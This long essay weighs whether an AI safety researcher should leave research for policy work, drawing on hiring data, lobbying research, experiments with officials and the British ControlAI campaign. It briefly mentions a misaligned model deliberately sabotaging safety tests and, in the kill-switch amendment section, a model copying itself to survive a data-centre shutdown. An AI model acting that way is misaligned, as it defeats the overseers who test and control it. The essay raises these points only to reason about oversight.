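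Automation could make an extra human researcher less valuable. If a model can run her experiments for the cost of the computing power, her laboratory loses little when she leaves. In the earlier example, the successor who produced 9 of researcher A's 10 units might be a model. Choosing what to try next is harder to automate, but models are improving at that too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. And if research is limited by chips rather than labour, a new researcher mostly competes with colleagues for the same machines.

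Claude could also make her more valuable, at least for a while. If it took over 26% of her work completely and she spent the saved time on the rest, she would get about 35% more done. If it took over 90%, she would get ten times as much done. Her output would keep growing as Claude took over more, and she would stop contributing only when none of the work needed her. The real gains are smaller because she has to check what Claude does.

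Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports this more hopeful view. It analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming tool between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically decided what to do and left the method to Claude, which did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. The study covers programming, so its findings may not apply to alignment research, where it is often unclear what a good result would look like.

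That difficulty may keep human researchers useful. A model that designs safety tests could make mistakes that only an expert would notice, and a misaligned model might make them on purpose. Someone will have to judge whether the results are right, and that may be one of the last parts of the work people can safely hand over. If so, automation strengthens the case for an exceptional researcher to stay but weakens it for an average one, who mainly contributed by running experiments.

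Automation also leaves less time to be useful in either career. If models will do nearly all the research in three years, a researcher who spends two years learning how government works has one year left to use what she learned, whereas she could do useful research from the first day. But rules adopted in those three years would govern the automated research that follows, so a year of influencing them might still be worth more than three years of research.

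Policy can also affect how much safety research the models do. Anthropic said that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July 2026, or 12% if only research carried out by AI is counted. It called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally. If computing power determines how much research gets done, a rule or agreement that doubled safety's share would roughly double the company's safety research, which no single researcher could do by continuing her own work. So even people who put research first have a reason to want somebody in policy arguing for such a rule.

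That person need not be a researcher, but someone has to check what the companies report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators will need to judge whether Claude really led the tasks it was rated as leading, and whether work labelled as safety research is any good. A researcher in such a post would still use the judgement that makes her valuable in the laboratory.

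## Which skills AI policy organisations lack

Few employers publish hiring records, which could show whether AI policy is short of technical knowledge or political skill and how hard good researchers are to replace. The 2026 review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* covered about three years of posts and documents but found "close to zero information" on what policy organisations need.

### Thousands of fellows, hundreds of them in policy

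The clearest numbers are for fellowships, training programmes that bring people into AI safety and often last a few months. The review estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Some 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for governance and policy, and their graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year, by the review's guess. The two totals overlap because the larger one includes some governance programmes.

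The 2025 headcount found about 1,100 people in the field, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The fellowships may therefore train about twice as many people in one year as the whole field employed in 2025. Only 79 of the non-technical staff worked for groups listed as advocacy, which fits Green-Lowe's finding that researchers far outnumber advocates. But the headcount is rough. It lists 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, while the institute reported about 250 in August 2025. A researcher at a Cambridge centre thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on relevant questions.

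Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but people apply to several, which gives them a better chance of getting into at least one. Someone with a 3% chance at each of ten programmes has about a 26% chance of getting into at least one, if the decisions are independent.

Despite all these applicants, at least a few of the governance programmes accepted fewer people than they had room for. The review's author thinks the programmes may have struggled to find applicants who met the basic requirements. They may also have overlooked some who did, because programmes that receive thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, and even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well.

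It is also unclear how many policy jobs there are for the graduates. Clay looked up more than 600 current and former fellows of nine programmes for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. Over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. The share was nearly a third each at ERA and at Talos, which prepares people for European policy work. ERA fellows often moved to or from the governance fellowship at GovAI, a British research centre. Some fellows may have wanted more training, but a lack of entry-level jobs could also explain the pattern.

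### What employers in the field want

The review's newest evidence on policy jobs is unpublished, so outsiders can't check it. It suggests a strong need for people who combine technical understanding with knowledge of policy, and for experienced political operators. The need for people with both kinds of knowledge is a reason for some researchers to move into policy, provided they learn policy. The need for operators supports Green-Lowe's position, but researchers can't fill it quickly because it takes years in politics to gain that experience.

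The author had been in the field for only four months and was less certain about policy than about any other topic in the review. The most thorough public account of policy hiring the author could find dates from 2023.

The evidence of a shortage is stronger in information security. Nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills. Regulators need these skills too, and very few programmes teach them. But AI models are getting better at security work, and the author would like someone to forecast how that will change the demand for people with these skills.

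In April 2026, several people who run training programmes argued that the field is shortest of generalists, meaning programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff, founders and others who run projects and organisations. They had talked to about 30 senior leaders. They counted around 20 research fellowships but only seven programmes for other kinds of work, which would train about 300 people that year. They reported that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who meet the core requirements. They also thought the field had more good policy ideas than people able to carry them out, and that extra researchers outside the top tenth were adding less than before.

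If they are right, the case for staying in research is weaker for an average researcher and stronger for an outstanding one. But they announced a programme for generalists in the same post, so they had an interest in readers believing there was a shortage. They also use "generalist" loosely. Two of their seven programmes prepare people for policy jobs in Washington and Brussels, so part of the shortage they describe may be of policy staff.

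Employers may have created some of this shortage. Their core requirements included commitment to the field's mission and a good knowledge of AI safety, which most experienced managers don't have. A reader who does operations at a think tank replied that a good programme manager can learn a new subject in two or three weeks, while managing people is much harder to teach. One of the authors answered that programme managers in small organisations make strategic decisions every week, and that people without the background tend to get them wrong. A policy group that wants to hire a former congressional aide faces the same choice between teaching an experienced person about AI and waiting for a committed junior to gain experience.

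### Governments as employers

The European AI Office, which enforces much of the EU's AI Act, took a long time to find a lead scientific adviser to guide its testing of AI models. The European Commission first looked among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that it would struggle to find an official with the right credentials. The Commission later advertised the post, with a deadline in December 2024. The post was still empty the following May despite dozens of applications, according to Euronews (2025). It went to an Oxford computer scientist around the time the office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI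 Office*.

The office also spent 18 months without a head for its AI safety unit, which employs most of the office's scientists. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the new head had two decades of experience in digital policy. The job therefore went to a policy specialist, whereas an outside expert took the top scientific post.

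Pay and hiring procedures made it harder for the EU AI Office to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025. EU staff pay little tax, but technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Only EU citizens could apply, and hiring took several months, during which some candidates accepted other jobs.

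The office did hire technical people, though. By 2026 it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to a Commission statement reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

Funding now seems to limit hiring more than a shortage of applicants does. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the European Commission's units for AI safety and for regulation and compliance had 71 people in total when enforcement began. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 more posts for 2027, if the budget allows. They were for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, without a breakdown by role.

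According to the advertisement, the office would consider technology specialists from machine learning, security, chips, social science or several other fields, and experience of regulation was only "an asset". Lawyers needed at least two years of relevant experience, including hands-on compliance work or investigations. A machine-learning researcher with EU citizenship could therefore apply without retraining. But the first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a maximum of six years in total, which may put off someone with a permanent job.

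Part-time advisory roles attract plenty of candidates. More than 700 people and organisations applied to join the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which has 174 members, according to Politecnico di Milano's *Nicola Gatti appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). An academic who wants to stay at her university may be easier to replace as a part-time adviser than as a full-time evaluator.

In Britain, about half of the jobs advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns went unfilled in 2024, and 70% of departments had trouble recruiting and keeping people with AI skills. Think Digital Partners (2025) took these figures from a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. CADE's *UK government’s AI ambitions face critical gaps, warns public accounts committee* attributes the vacancies largely to competition from private companies. However, the figures cover all kinds of digital jobs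 and don't show how many involved AI policy.

The AI Security Institute has found hiring much easier than the AI Office has. About 90 of its 250 staff were technical in August 2025, two years after it opened, and at least two people left the AI Office for it that year. According to Transformer, it can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It also began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget, and has no law to enforce. It's unclear which of these differences mattered most, but the institute's growth suggests that many technical people will work for a government on the right terms.

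Comparable vacancy figures for AI posts in the US are hard to find. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer even average AI specialists. The institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, also complains that federal hiring is slow and that CAISI lacks proper funding and a basis in law. CAISI has publicly invited AI experts to come forward, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest research as well as federal jobs. The president's science adviser told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). These sources don't show how many posts CAISI can't fill, or how many good applicants it would turn away for lack of money.

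### How an employer can have 300 applicants and nobody to hire

An employer with several requirements can easily reject everyone. Suppose a job requires someone who can judge a technical test, has worked in government and can move to Brussels, and one applicant in ten meets each requirement. If the requirements are unrelated, only one applicant in a thousand meets all three. With 300 applicants, there is about a 74% chance that nobody qualifies. If the employer drops one requirement, it can expect three qualified applicants. A rejected researcher should therefore find out which requirement she failed to meet and whether the employer would waive it.

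Posts also stay empty because the pay is too low, which strengthens the case for a candidate who will accept a government salary, though perhaps only modestly. In the earlier example, suppose researcher A raises her estimate of the chance that the policy post would otherwise stay empty from 30% to 50%, the share of posts left unfilled in the British campaigns. The value of her move rises only from 3.25 to 3.75 units a year, because she had already assumed a good chance that policy specialist B, if displaced, would find another empty post.

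Employers who say they need more people often mean experienced people. The review's author found that technical organisations have plenty of promising juniors but too few seniors to supervise them, so they hire mainly people who can work alone. Advances in AI seem to be reducing the demand for juniors further. The researcher with the CAISI offer is already a senior evaluator but would be a novice lobbyist. She could help with a shortage of evaluators immediately, but could do little about a shortage of experienced lobbyists, even if it lasted for years.

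Other shortages may end before a career changer is ready. Suppose 400 people finish governance fellowships each year and half stay in the field. Someone who spends two years retraining would then compete with 400 more people for jobs in a field that had about 500 non-technical staff in 2025. The British government also plans to double the share of its workforce in digital roles to 10% by 2030, partly through apprenticeships, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

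Training programmes are also adapting to the demand for other skills. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers three months of work on projects other than traditional research and welcomes people from communications and policy. Shortages of senior staff will probably last longer because experience takes years to gain, but the field can recruit people who gained theirs elsewhere. For example, IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a former senior US Army official with more than two decades in national security and technology policy.

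### Which view fits which posts

The evidence moderately supports recruiting more technical people for government posts that involve testing models or investigating companies. Public bodies in Brussels and Washington are asking for them, and pay far less than industry does. But if the budget covers only 40 posts, an extra applicant will add little unless she is far better than the person who would otherwise be hired or has a rare specialism, such as protecting model weights.

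Green-Lowe's view is more plausible for lobbying, managing campaigns and running policy organisations, but the support is weak because most of the evidence is unpublished or comes from people recruiting for their own programmes. The evidence also supports hiring people who already have political or managerial experience, and gives little reason to think that employers want retrained researchers for these jobs.

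Junior policy research looks crowded, with hundreds of new graduates a year and many fellows going on to a second fellowship. An established researcher would give up a lot to compete for junior posts, and would probably add little unless the work required her technical knowledge.

The data are least useful for deciding whether she should stay in research. They suggest that her laboratory would struggle to replace her if she is senior, but they can't show how valuable her research is, since employers can spend months trying to fill an unimportant job. Evidence that senior evaluators are scarce supports both leaving and staying, because scarcity makes her more useful to CAISI and her departure more damaging to the laboratory.

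## Whether knowledge or connections move policymakers

The researcher with the CAISI offer has technical knowledge that few officials have but hardly any contacts in Washington, while a former congressional aide would have many contacts and little technical knowledge. Which of them would change more decisions depends partly on whether officials respond to the information itself or to the person who gives it to them. Economists and political scientists have studied this question for lobbyists, mayors and state legislators. Most of their evidence is about matters such as tax letters and veterans' benefits, so applying it to AI takes some care.

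### What lobbying clients pay for

American lobbying firms have to report what each client pays them, which issues they worked on and which lobbyists did the work. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, used these reports to follow former congressional aides who had become lobbyists. These lobbyists know how Congress works and also have a personal link to a former boss. When the boss retires or loses an election, the lobbyist keeps the knowledge but the link loses most of its value. Comparing the change in the lobbyist's revenue with the change for lobbyists whose former bosses stayed therefore gives an idea of what the link was worth.

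Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that when a senator left the Senate, the lobbying revenue of the senator's former aides fell by 24% on average, or about $182,000 a year for a typical former aide. Their revenue had not been falling beforehand. It dropped within six months and was still about 20% lower three years later. Former aides to members of the House of Representatives had no clear loss on average, but they lost 35% if the departing member sat on the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law. Losses were similar for former aides to senators on the Finance and Appropriations committees, and there was no clear loss when the senator sat on neither. Only 88 lobbyists in the sample lost a senator, so the figures for single committees are based on few people.

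The drop could have happened even if clients were paying for knowledge rather than friendship. Someone who has worked for a senator for years knows which arguments the senator finds persuasive and which local employers the senator worries about, and that knowledge becomes useless when the senator leaves.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared expertise and connections using records of about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to the politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues. When politicians changed committees, connected lobbyists tended to follow them to their new issues. A lobbyist who mainly sells expertise in health would instead be expected to stay with health when a legislator moves from a health committee to a defence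 committee. The overlap between a lobbyist's work and a politician's new issues was 17% to 77% higher if the two were connected, depending on the statistical controls. Specialists followed less than others did, and lobbyists didn't follow politicians of the opposite party.

Clients also paid more for connections than for expertise. They paid 8% to 10% more for work by a team that included someone with a relevant connection, and 3% to 5% more if it included a relevant specialist. At the average of $63,200 per report, those premiums come to roughly $5,000 to $6,300 for the connection and $1,900 to $3,200 for the specialist. When Bertrand and colleagues compared individual lobbyists instead of teams, they found no premium for specialists.

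They did find signs that politicians value expertise. About 17% of the non-specialists connected to a politician belonged to the opposite party, and the share was about nine percentage points higher among specialists. This makes sense if politicians want information from specialists, because advisers with opposite biases can check each other's claims. But specialists from the opposite party made up only 7.6% of a typical politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the same party made up 59.1%.

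For a machine-learning researcher, the comparison's main weakness is how it defines a specialist. It counts someone who has lobbied only on telecommunications for ten years, even if they don't know how a network works. Bertrand and colleagues noticed that large lobbying firms employ few people with technical training, even when they lobby on biotechnology or nuclear energy. Their clients presumably have their own scientists and need help getting officials to listen to them. So the low premium for specialists doesn't show that officials would ignore a scientist.

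### Why fees are a poor measure of influence

A fee reflects what a client hopes to get. Neither study measured whether clients got the policies they wanted, and Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that clients did. In their review of the field, *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, Bombardini and Trebbi list how to measure the effect of lobbying on policy among the main unsolved methodological problems.

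Fees also depend on scarcity. Suppose changing a senator's mind takes both a meeting and a sound technical argument, and three people can arrange the meeting while a hundred can supply the argument. The three will collect most of the money, although the argument is just as necessary. Bertrand and colleagues interpret their results this way. When Congress became busier with an issue, specialists in that issue didn't earn higher fees, apparently because non-specialists met the extra demand. Non-specialists would find it harder to step in and judge whether a developer has tested a model properly, so expertise may be scarcer in parts of AI policy than in lobbying as a whole.

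Lobbyists can also earn large fees while changing policy very little. If two rival companies each pay a lobbyist $200,000 and the lobbyists cancel each other out, the records show $400,000 of revenue and the law stays the same. An academic who talks a committee out of a bad definition influences policy without earning any lobbying revenue, as does a civil servant who corrects a rule before it comes out. The researcher would have the civil servant's kind of influence at CAISI.

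### What mayors did with research findings

Experiments can measure influence more directly by recording what officials do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment run with a Brazilian association of local governments that was holding a convention for newly elected mayors. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter explained how such letters work and what trials elsewhere had found. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls.

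About 32% of the towns in the comparison group were using reminders, and attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, or about 334, so the sessions probably led some 34 towns to adopt the policy. That is a lot for a few days of presentations, but the true effect of attending could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20 points.

Hjort and colleagues ran a second experiment to see how research changes officials' beliefs. They asked 764 local officials to guess how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, then showed them the result of a real trial. On average, the officials moved about a third of the way towards the result:

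*new belief ≈ old belief + 0.3 × (trial result − old belief)*

An official who had expected a gain of 10 points would expect about 19 after reading about a gain of 40. Officials gave more weight to large trials than to small ones, though about a quarter didn't change their estimate at all. On average, they gave up lottery tickets worth roughly $36 to see a trial's result. But *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) found that most American state legislators in a field experiment had no interest in learning what the public thought.

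Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and politically harmless. They also point out that a recommendation with no evidence behind it might have worked equally well. An association the mayors trusted organised the session where they heard about the letters, and the names of Columbia and Harvard were attached to it. The experiment therefore shows only what effect research can have when someone has arranged a good introduction.

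### Cities that ignored their own results

Even officials who help to run a trial may not act on it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, checked what became of 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies psychology to public services. Most of the trials tested a new letter or email, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. City staff helped to design the messages and dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested improvements in only 27% of cases.

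| Trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| New message did worse | 25% |
| New message did better, but perhaps by chance | 25% |
| New message clearly did better | 30% |
| City already sent a similar message | 67% (14 of 21) |
| City had sent nothing similar before | 12% (6 of 52) |

The strength of the evidence made little difference. Messages with larger effects were adopted somewhat more often, but that could easily be chance. The most important factor was whether the city already had a similar message to change. If a city sends bills every month, someone already has the job of sending them, and changing the wording takes that person an afternoon, whereas a new message requires someone to take on a permanent task. When the cities failed to adopt a new message, they generally sent nothing.

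Academics and members of "nudge units" had expected adoption to be 11 percentage points more common for existing messages, but the gap was 55 points. DellaVigna and colleagues found a similar gap among trials within a single city and among emails, which cost almost nothing to send. The cities didn't choose at random which trials would use existing messages, so some other difference could explain part of the gap. But city employees gave a similar account, saying that it would help most if leaders made adoption a priority and rating stronger evidence among the least helpful changes. Adoption was also more common where the staff member who had worked on the trial was still there (33% versus 19%), though with so few trials this difference may be due to chance.

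DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the research session had probably had a larger effect in towns that already sent some kind of reminder. These results give the researcher a reason to look for existing procedures she could improve. If CAISI already tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, she may be able to replace a weak test within weeks. A proposal for a new testing programme could fail even with better evidence, because it needs a budget, staff and a senior official who wants it.

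### The same briefing from two people

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, took a job in a Southern state legislature with a caucus of legislators interested in veterans' issues. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he said that he met about 75 legislators to brief them on bills, choosing at random which bills to cover with each one. A briefing raised the share of legislators who publicly backed a bill by about five percentage points, from a little under 10%. The briefings pointed out a drafting error in one bill, and legislators who heard about it became less likely to support that bill. They were evidently responding to what he told them as well as to the attention.

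A year later, he and two colleagues tested whether the messenger mattered. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) covers 81 legislators who were eligible for briefings on 16 veterans' bills. A caucus staffer briefed some of them. Others heard the same information from a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues, had once been an intern in the legislature and hosted a local television show. Both messengers met nearly everyone on their lists. Legislators in the comparison group sponsored a given bill 16.3% of the time, compared with 26.7% for those on the staffer's list and 13.5% for those on the veteran's.

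Camp and colleagues conclude that the information was influential when it came from the staffer, and suggest that legislators find non-partisan staff more credible than advocates. The evidence for this is weak. The staffer happened to brief legislators disproportionately often on two bills that were popular anyway. Adjusting for this and other differences cuts the staffer's effect from about 10 points to 4, with a standard error of 3.1, so the remaining effect could easily be due to chance. The experiment also had only one staffer and one campaigner, and the staffer, who had briefed legislators in the same building the year before, may have been better at it or better liked.

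In three further experiments, professional lobbyists emailed research on college funding to around 200 legislators in a Northern state and asked them to tweet their support. The research had no detectable effect. Hardly anyone tweeted with or without it, and in the last experiment nobody did. A request for a tweet is a poor test of lobbying, since a legislator could back the funding in committee without saying so publicly. The bills or budget items in all four experiments were also well advanced. Camp and colleagues think lobbyists may have more influence earlier, while a bill is still being written. A technical expert probably does too. For example, a comment on the undefined word "operations" led officials to rewrite a calculation while they were revising the chip controls.

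Where a lobbyist meets a legislator's aide can also matter. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Grose and others in which taking an aide out to dinner made the legislator 12 percentage points more likely to support an education item in public. Meetings in the capitol building had no such effect. In another experiment, by Yan, phone calls from an interest group's staff won no extra support for its bill, though calls from constituents may have.

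Camp and colleagues also borrow a more general argument from statisticians. Researchers have suggested that party leaders, donors, reporters, constituents and lobbyists all sway legislators. These influences can't all be large, consistent and independent, so a legislator must ignore most appeals most of the time. Most briefings will therefore probably change nothing, as Narayanan and Kapoor found in their own dealings with policymakers.

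### When one legislator persuades another

A briefing may influence people who did not attend it. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, found that legislators who shared an office with someone who had received a briefing also became more likely to support the bill. He concluded that changing one person's mind can lead others to follow.

Zelizer (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"*, reports that in the second of his two experiments, a staff briefing raised support by 16.7 points among the legislators who received it and by 18.0 points among their officemates. After he adjusted for differences between the bills and between the legislators, the effects fell to 4.4 and 6.4 points, and only the effect on officemates remained statistically significant. It would be strange if legislators learned more from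 an officemate's account than from the briefing itself, so the two effects are probably similar in size, and both are uncertain. This seems to be the same experiment that compared the staffer with the campaigner, so it adds little independent support.

If officemates do respond about as strongly as the person briefed, each briefing achieves roughly twice as much as it seems to. Choosing the right person to brief also becomes more important. A legislator whom colleagues trust on technology, such as the former chip designer Bill Foster, might pass an argument on to dozens of others. An experienced aide would know who these legislators are, while a researcher new to policy might brief a member with little influence on colleagues. This is a good reason for the two to work together, with the researcher supplying the argument and the aide choosing whom to brief.

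### What carries over to AI

Many officials have yet to form settled views about AI, which should make them easier to persuade than people with long-held positions on an issue such as tax, but also easier for the next visitor to persuade back. Suppose an official rates the feasibility of tracking chips at 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, and responds to claims as the Brazilian officials responded to trials. A researcher argues for 90, which moves the official to 62. A chipmaker's lobbyist then argues for 10, which brings the official down to about 46. In the opposite order, the official would have ended up at about 54. One good briefing therefore achieves little if the other side keeps lobbying. An official who can tell a strong study from a weak one would be harder to sway, so helping officials learn to do that may be worth more than any single fact.

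The speed of AI development also makes a lasting relationship more valuable. Reminder letters still worked two years after the mayors heard about them, but a briefing on what AI models can do may be out of date within months. Officials need someone they can call when a new model comes out, and they are more likely to call someone they know. The researcher's knowledge and connections would then support each other. If she worked at CAISI, she would have both, at least with her colleagues. As a visiting adviser, she would have to build relationships in her spare time.

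The Brazilian result probably doesn't carry over to laws that powerful companies oppose. Nobody was paying lobbyists to oppose reminder letters, so a mayor who learned that they worked had little reason not to send them. A senator who learns that a testing law would work may still vote against it because of jobs, donors or party loyalty. Technical knowledge didn't settle the decision to sell H200 chips to China either. Information is most likely to help when officials agree on a goal but don't know how to achieve it, such as when they have to define a chip's processing power or decide how to test a model. On a contested bill, someone who knows how to build a majority would probably add more than someone with technical knowledge.

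One trial that DellaVigna and colleagues list gave 301 deputy ministers in Pakistan training in AI and measured their support for using it in policy. Such training could make officials keener to use AI without making them better at regulating it.

A researcher might also worry that officials will stop listening to her if she campaigns for a bill. The veterans' experiment partly supports this worry, since the well-known campaigner persuaded nobody. But he was one person, and officials may respond differently to a scientist who takes sides than to a campaigner with no technical standing. In the lobbying records, however, politicians' connections to specialists crossed party lines more often than their connections to other lobbyists did, so officials don't necessarily stop listening to an expert whose political allegiance they know. If she avoids what Pielke calls stealth advocacy and keeps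 her preferences separate from her findings, an official who dislikes the bill can still use the findings.

Connections can also disappear suddenly, as they do for a senator's former aides when the senator leaves office. If the researcher gets to know only political appointees, she may have to start again after an election. Career civil servants are more likely to be there in five years, and they already run the procedures where a better test is most likely to last.

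## What AI researchers have achieved by advising and campaigning

If the researcher turned down the CAISI job, she could still try to influence policy from outside government. Several people with little political experience have tried this, and their results give some idea of what she might achieve. Unlike the experiment with Brazilian mayors, these efforts had no comparison group, so any estimate of what would have happened without them is partly guesswork.

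### Two months in Congress

In March 2023 Akash Wasil began working on AI governance at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. He had written for a student politics magazine but had done hardly any policy work. When he asked others in AI governance how congressional staff saw the risks of AI, he found that most had never spoken to any staff. He asked 10 to 20 people whether he should go to Washington to find out. Several encouraged him, most thought the idea important but confusing, and one prominent figure told him not to go.

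In May and June, Akash Wasil held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers, which he and hath discuss in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Many of the meetings came from one short mass email to aides who covered technology. Wasil had expected the staffers to treat human extinction as science fiction, but they were grateful to meet someone who would explain what a language model was.

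But only about a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing an AI bill or playing a central part in someone else's. Wasil counted about four aides who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help pass a law, or roughly one for every 15 meetings. He thought most of the trip's value came from finding them.

Wasil introduced many of his allies to Thomas Larsen, who was setting up the Center for AI Policy. Green-Lowe later ran the center, which closed without getting its proposed law through Congress. Some of the aides would have learned about AI without Wasil, because ChatGPT had already made them want to. He may have helped them learn a few months sooner and made sure that the first person to explain AI to them wasn't a company lobbyist.

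He also made beginner's mistakes. Many aides asked to see a draft bill, and he didn't have one. He had helped write a response of more than 20 pages to a government consultation, but he didn't start handing out a one-page summary until halfway through the trip. An experienced lobbyist could have warned him about all this before he left.

One reader of the dialogue had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 and admitted to being one of many "socially-inept" newcomers there. The reader thought the work required more charm than all but a few people interested in science have, and advised anyone considering it to visit first and let people there judge them. This was one person's impression, and Wasil's meetings seem to have gone well without that much charm, though he admits that aides are polite to everyone.

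The reader's other, more serious criticism was that Wasil hadn't mentioned congressional committees or their chairs, although a bill rarely advances without them. According to the reader, the least powerful members of Congress are the easiest to meet, and their staff are skilled at making visitors feel heard. Wasil replied that committees are extremely important, especially for anyone promoting a particular bill. The reader had left domestic AI policy more than three years earlier and didn't claim to know how Congress now made AI policy. But finding four useful allies in some 60 meetings is about what one would expect if the reader was right.

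### ControlAI and the British Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, has tried the same approach on a larger scale. It started contacting British politicians in December 2024, when it knew none of them. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, recalls looking first for politicians interested in AI. This was slow, so the team began writing to politicians without an introduction and following up with those who didn't answer. More agreed to a 45-minute briefing than García Martínez had expected.

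At least 80% of the people García Martínez met knew AI mainly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One assumed that if a company was building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. ControlAI had heard at the start that legislators would never sign a statement that mentioned extinction. But by mid-May 2025, one in three of the more than 70 politicians García Martínez had briefed had signed.

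The campaign had grown to 125 signatories by May 5, 2026, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, with 93 in the Westminster Parliament and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings, and almost half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after being briefed. At that rate, 160 meetings would have produced at most 78 signatures, so dozens of people must have signed without needing a briefing to persuade them.

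Signing the statement commits a politician to less than the word "extinction" suggests. Signatories acknowledge that scientists and company leaders have called extinction a risk, agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. A member of the governing party could sign it without opposing anything the government had promised.

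lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. They belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft, all of which they disclose. Their figures also allow a less flattering comparison. The 93 Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were members of the House of Commons, or 7% of its members, after 16 months. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. However, it had a wealthy chairman, and 61% of the public already supported a referendum.

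The number of signatures is also a poor predictor of whether a law will follow. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law won the support of 412 MPs for a parliamentary motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. The campaign could draw on at least 120 staff, a coalition of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 people who wrote to their MPs. ControlAI is attempting something similar with a tiny fraction of those resources, on a subject that few voters had heard of when it started.

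### From signatures to a bill

ControlAI's supporters have put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda. The campaign led to two House of Lords debates. Lord Hunt opened one of them, on an international moratorium, in January 2026 and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A few days later in the Lords, a minister promised only to legislate "where necessary" and without "stifling innovation" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

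In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI had helped him draft the amendment. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the text that MPs debated in June, which would let the government take powers to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, if the system was contributing to a security breach that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have to install equipment to carry out such an order and hold regular exercises. Ministers would have to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause such an emergency, including superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that the amendment could contain the first legal definition of superintelligence anywhere.

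The amendment wouldn't let British ministers switch off a model running in Virginia, and a model that had copied itself elsewhere might survive the shutdown of one data centre. Someone would also have to work out how to shut down a data centre without cutting off the hospitals and banks that depend on it. The amendment leaves such technical details to later regulations, so engineers' advice would be more useful after it passed than before.

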